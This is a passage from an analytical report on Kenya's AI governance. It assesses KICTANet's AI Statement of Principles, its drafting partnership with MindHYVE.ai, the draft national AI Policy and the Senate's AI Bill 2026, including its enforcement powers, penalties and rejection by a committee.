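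In the Strategy's tables, the indicator for sustainable infrastructure is the percentage of green energy powering data centres, which doesn't measure their water use or electronic waste. In its later comments on the AI Policy, CIPESA (2026), a regional digital-policy organisation, recommended independent checks on environmental disclosures.

The second assessment is Muchiri's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), published by the University of Cape Town. Muchiri praises the Strategy's vision, eight guiding principles and public participation, but argues that it treats local communities as sources of data, validators of systems and passive consumers. In Muchiri's view, communities also create and look after knowledge, and customary law already has ways to govern it. The Strategy relies on intellectual property law instead. Muchiri mentions a case in which exclusive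 rights over a compilation of African languages restricted further research on those languages.

Muchiri's praise for participation is too generous, because it treats the consultation as satisfying the constitution without discussing the five-day comment period or the lack of any published response to comments. The argument about communities is stronger, and it overlaps with Akello and Chetty's call for collective data rights. If a company trained a speech system on recordings of a small language, each speaker might consent to the use of their own voice, but the community would have no say over who owned the collection or who could use it next. The Strategy promises "data sovereignty", but mostly through government measures such as data residency rules and state control of access to data. It has no equivalent mechanism for communities to control their own data.

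## What rights-based rules does KICTANet recommend, and have they been adopted?

KICTANet's fullest published position on AI is the Kenya AI Statement of Principles, which it helped develop in January 2025. The Statement covers much of what a rights-based law would need to protect, but KICTANet's accounts of it describe no way to enforce it. The government's draft AI Policy has since taken up many of the same aims, and a Senate bill would have made several of them binding. Neither the policy nor the bill was in force by early December 2026.

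### The AI Statement of Principles

The ICT ministry and KICTANet held a workshop on the draft Statement in Nairobi in late January 2025, with support from the UK government. Mujesia (2025), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Kenya*, lists five values: AI should be safe, sustainable, secure, trustworthy and inclusive. Eight principles accompany these values. KICTANet's *Kenya Emerges as a Leader in Responsible AI Development* describes the network as "instrumental" in developing the Statement, so it is fair to treat the contents as KICTANet's recommendations. However, the Statement is a shared text and may leave out measures KICTANet would have recommended on its own.

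The workshop opened nine days after the deadline for written comments on the draft Strategy. One of its aims was to find ways to build the principles into the Strategy, so KICTANet and the other participants had a second chance to influence the text.

Six of the principles correspond to rights in Kenya's constitution. The Statement doesn't assign each duty to a specific party, so the table shows who would most naturally be responsible for it.

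| Principle | Right it would protect | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design and accountability | Human dignity (Article 28) | Developers and the organisations that use their systems |
| Equity and fairness | Equality and freedom from discrimination (Article 27) | The same |
| Transparency and public trust | Access to information (Article 35) and fair administrative action (Article 47) | Public bodies and companies that use AI to make decisions |
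| Safety, security and resilience | Privacy (Article 31) and security of the person (Article 29) | Developers and operators |
| Environmental sustainability | A clean and healthy environment (Article 42) | Data-centre operators, mainly |
| Inclusive participation and cultural relevance | Public participation (Article 10) | Government |

The other two principles, on international collaboration and adaptive regulation, concern how governments work and give an individual nothing to claim.

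The Statement calls on government, companies, civil society and the international community to put the principles into practice, but it leaves open who is responsible for what. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application may be unable to explain why unless the developer of its scoring software discloses details that the developer considers a trade secret. A transparency rule has to specify whether the bank must obtain those details or the developer must supply them, and who checks compliance.

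Musumba reports in *Kenya AI Statement of Priniciples Workshop* that panellists made more specific suggestions, including labels and watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content. A regulator could check compliance with a labelling rule fairly easily. Musumba was KICTANet's AI consultant, but the article attributes the idea to the panellists, so it isn't an institutional position.

### What the cybersecurity memorandum adds

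KICTANet was far more specific in its April 2025 memorandum on the draft Cybersecurity Strategy. The memorandum covers a different subject, but KICTANet submitted it in its own name, and it shows how the network thinks about enforcement.

According to Sama, KICTANet argued that Kenya relied too heavily on criminal law, including the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, and neglected prevention. It wanted the country to move away from "an overly punitive approach". It proposed mandatory vulnerability assessments in each sector and minimum standards for critical systems such as mobile money. It also proposed letting people without internet access report cybercrime through short codes on basic phones, and publishing audits of the reporting channels' security. KICTANet recommended that existing agencies get clearer mandates and cooperate, instead of the country creating new ones.

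If KICTANet reasoned the same way about AI, it would favour checks before a system goes into use and be wary of prison terms and a new regulator. This is only an inference, and the case against a new regulator is weaker for AI because no Kenyan regulator is specifically responsible for it, whereas cybersecurity already had several agencies with overlapping duties.

### From commenting to drafting

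In June 2025, KICTANet, which had previously commented on texts written by others, agreed to help write one. It signed an agreement with MindHYVE.ai, a Californian AI developer, and DV8 Infosystems, which installs MindHYVE.ai's systems. The three committed to refining the Strategy and delivering a "publication-ready policy framework" to the government, according to a company press release, *MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems Sign MoU with KICTANet* (2025). Waweru reported this under a headline about Kenya partnering with American firms, but no government body was a party to the agreement.

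MindHYVE.ai's involvement is a concern because it sells the sort of product an AI policy would regulate. On 5 June, a week before the KICTANet announcement, it signed an agreement with the Kenya Private Sector Alliance, a business association, to deploy its AI agents across the country. *KEPSA and MindHYVE.ai™ Sign Strategic Agreement* (2025) also lists "innovation policy co-creation" among that deal's aims. If one of these agents, running on a small pharmacy's website, gives a customer dangerous advice, policymakers have to decide whether the pharmacy or the supplier pays, and the supplier would clearly prefer the pharmacy. Such a company can offer useful technical evidence, but it shouldn't draft the liability rules.

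Nobody appears to have put this objection to KICTANet publicly, and KICTANet does not appear to have addressed it. In the press release, KICTANet's chief executive, Grace Githaiga, welcomed partners that "recognize the societal weight of this policy work". The release also describes the planned review as inclusive and open to many stakeholders, which would bring in other views but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. There is no sign that the two firms wrote any part of the government's draft, and press accounts of the drafting don't mention them.

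The government began developing its own national AI and emerging technologies policy in November 2025, at a workshop the ministry organised with KICTANet and UK International Development, according to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025). Ali Hussein, who had mocked the Society Bill's wording on the mailing list, attended as KICTANet's chairman. The ministry then set up a technical committee with members from government, universities, civil society and startups. iAfrica described KICTANet as the "lead implementing partner". An adviser at the British High Commission said the UK's role was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed.

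There's a good case for KICTANet taking part, because a text is easier to influence before it is written, but the role makes it harder for KICTANet to act as a critic. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026) directed the public's comments to the committee responsible for the draft. If KICTANet had compiled a critical memorandum from its members, as it offered to do for the Strategy, it would have been submitting the memorandum to a process it helped to run. KICTANet could reduce this problem by publishing what it proposed during the drafting and how much UK money it received, if any, but it does not appear to have done so.

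### The draft AI Policy

The committee had planned to finish by June 2026, but the ministry only opened the draft for comment in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the consultation ran from 21 July to 4 August. Commenters had two weeks, an improvement on the five days for the draft Strategy, but they again had to supply exact replacement wording. KICTANet does not appear to have published a submission.

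The AI Policy also covers technologies such as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing. To be covered, a technology must meet at least two of four tests, which include rapid change and gaps in existing law (Khusoko, 2026).

Several of the Statement's principles have counterparts in the draft. Issaias and Khaoma (2026), in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, an analysis from the law firm Bowmans, describe the following proposals:

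- protections for children and other vulnerable groups
- transparency and explainability requirements
- human oversight
- reporting and investigation of AI failures
- complaints, appeals and redress

The draft also goes further than the Statement by acknowledging that developers, vendors and users may share responsibility for harm. However, it leaves the division of liability to future legislation and, as Issaias and Khaoma point out, the policy would not create binding obligations.

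*CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, by Kambua, summarises a critical submission that CIPESA sent the committee in August. CIPESA doubted that the proposed AI Council would be independent enough, and wanted it to have explicit powers to audit systems, demand information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament. The power to demand information may matter most, because without it people who complain about a decision would have to prove what happened inside a system they can't see.

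CIPESA also asked for mandatory assessments of how high-risk systems affect human rights and gender equality, and for clear liability rules so that people harmed by AI could get redress. These requests would turn the fairness and accountability principles into duties that a regulator could check. CIPESA warned that many Kenyan institutions lack money and expertise, so new powers would achieve little without staff to use them.

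KICTANet also asked for civil society to have a seat on the steering committee, the top decision-making level in the draft. The omission is odd because KICTANet helped produce the policy, and inclusive participation is one of the Statement's principles. The Council is also a new institution, and KICTANet had advised against creating new institutions for cybersecurity. These points don't show that KICTANet changed its mind, because the ministry led the drafting and may have overruled it.

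CIPESA's complaint about duplication was well founded. Section 3.5.1 of the draft promises a new Act to set up the Council, but does not mention that the Senate already had a bill to create a different AI regulator.

### The AI Bill 2026

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill, which the Senate published on 19 February 2026, came closer to providing enforceable rights than the draft AI Policy did. Two weeks earlier, the High Court had issued an order on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality (iAfrica, 2026).

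According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the bill would have an AI Commissioner sort systems into four levels of risk. Before deploying a high-risk system, providers and deployers would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights. The Commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems and could inspect premises and records, investigate complaints, issue enforcement notices and impose fines.

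To see how this differs from the other two texts, suppose a county uses software to choose which households receive cash support, and the software leaves out a widow because she has no record of mobile-money payments.

Under the Statement, the county has probably ignored the fairness principle, but the widow has nowhere to file a complaint on that basis. The draft AI Policy includes complaints and redress, but a later Act would have to make them binding. Under the bill, the software would count as high-risk because the county uses it in public administration. The county would have had to assess the software before using it and allow for human intervention in her case. The Commissioner could investigate her complaint, but the digest lists no power to award her the payments she missed.

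The Commissioner's independence was also questionable. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the President would nominate one for Parliament's approval. But the President could remove the Commissioner for incompetence, among other grounds, on a minister's recommendation. The Public Service Commission would first investigate any complaint from the public, and the Commissioner could submit a defence. The Commissioner might still be reluctant to fine a ministry whose head could recommend dismissal.

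Under the new bill, deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could bring a fine of up to KES 5 million, up to two years in prison, or both. The early Society Bill had the same maximum prison term and a maximum fine of KES 1 million, but it punished firms merely for operating without a licence. The new bill's penalties are easier to defend because they mostly targeted specific failures.

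Some of the penalties were badly matched to the harm. Failing to assess a system's effect on jobs carried the maximum fine of KES 5 million, while breaching the Commissioner's ethical guidelines in a way that caused discrimination carried up to KES 1 million and six months in prison. The second offence would also let an unelected official in effect change what counted as a crime, because the Commissioner would write the guidelines.

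KICTANet does not appear to have published a view on the bill. The cybersecurity memorandum suggests that it would have disliked the prison terms and perhaps the new office, but would probably have welcomed the advance assessments. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026) criticised the bill for having no provision to protect children from the specific harms of AI. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* argued that existing regulators could do much of the Commissioner's work, citing the Central Bank's supervision of banking technology as an example. That works for a bank's lending software, but the Central Bank doesn't supervise the software an employer uses for hiring.

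### Where both proposals stand

The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October 2026. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, the committee objected that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi also mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, but neither appears in the digest's account of the bill's offices and penalties.

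On 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported a second reason, that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The Strategy also puts policy before statute. If the penalties were the problem, the committee could have proposed lower ones and kept the impact assessments and the public register. Waiting for the policy delays those protections too.

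The recommendation does not end the bill, because the Senate decides that. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) listed it as awaiting its second reading in August, with no recorded vote, and there is no report of a vote since. The AI Policy also appears unfinished, since the committee was still waiting for it in December.

The government has continued to treat AI partly as a matter for criminal law. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described its approach in July as a dedicated AI bill combined with tighter cybercrime law. KICTANet had criticised this reliance on criminal law in its cybersecurity memorandum the year before. In December, a government technical committee proposed a national framework against deepfakes and AI-enabled cyber threats (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats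 and Deepfakes*).
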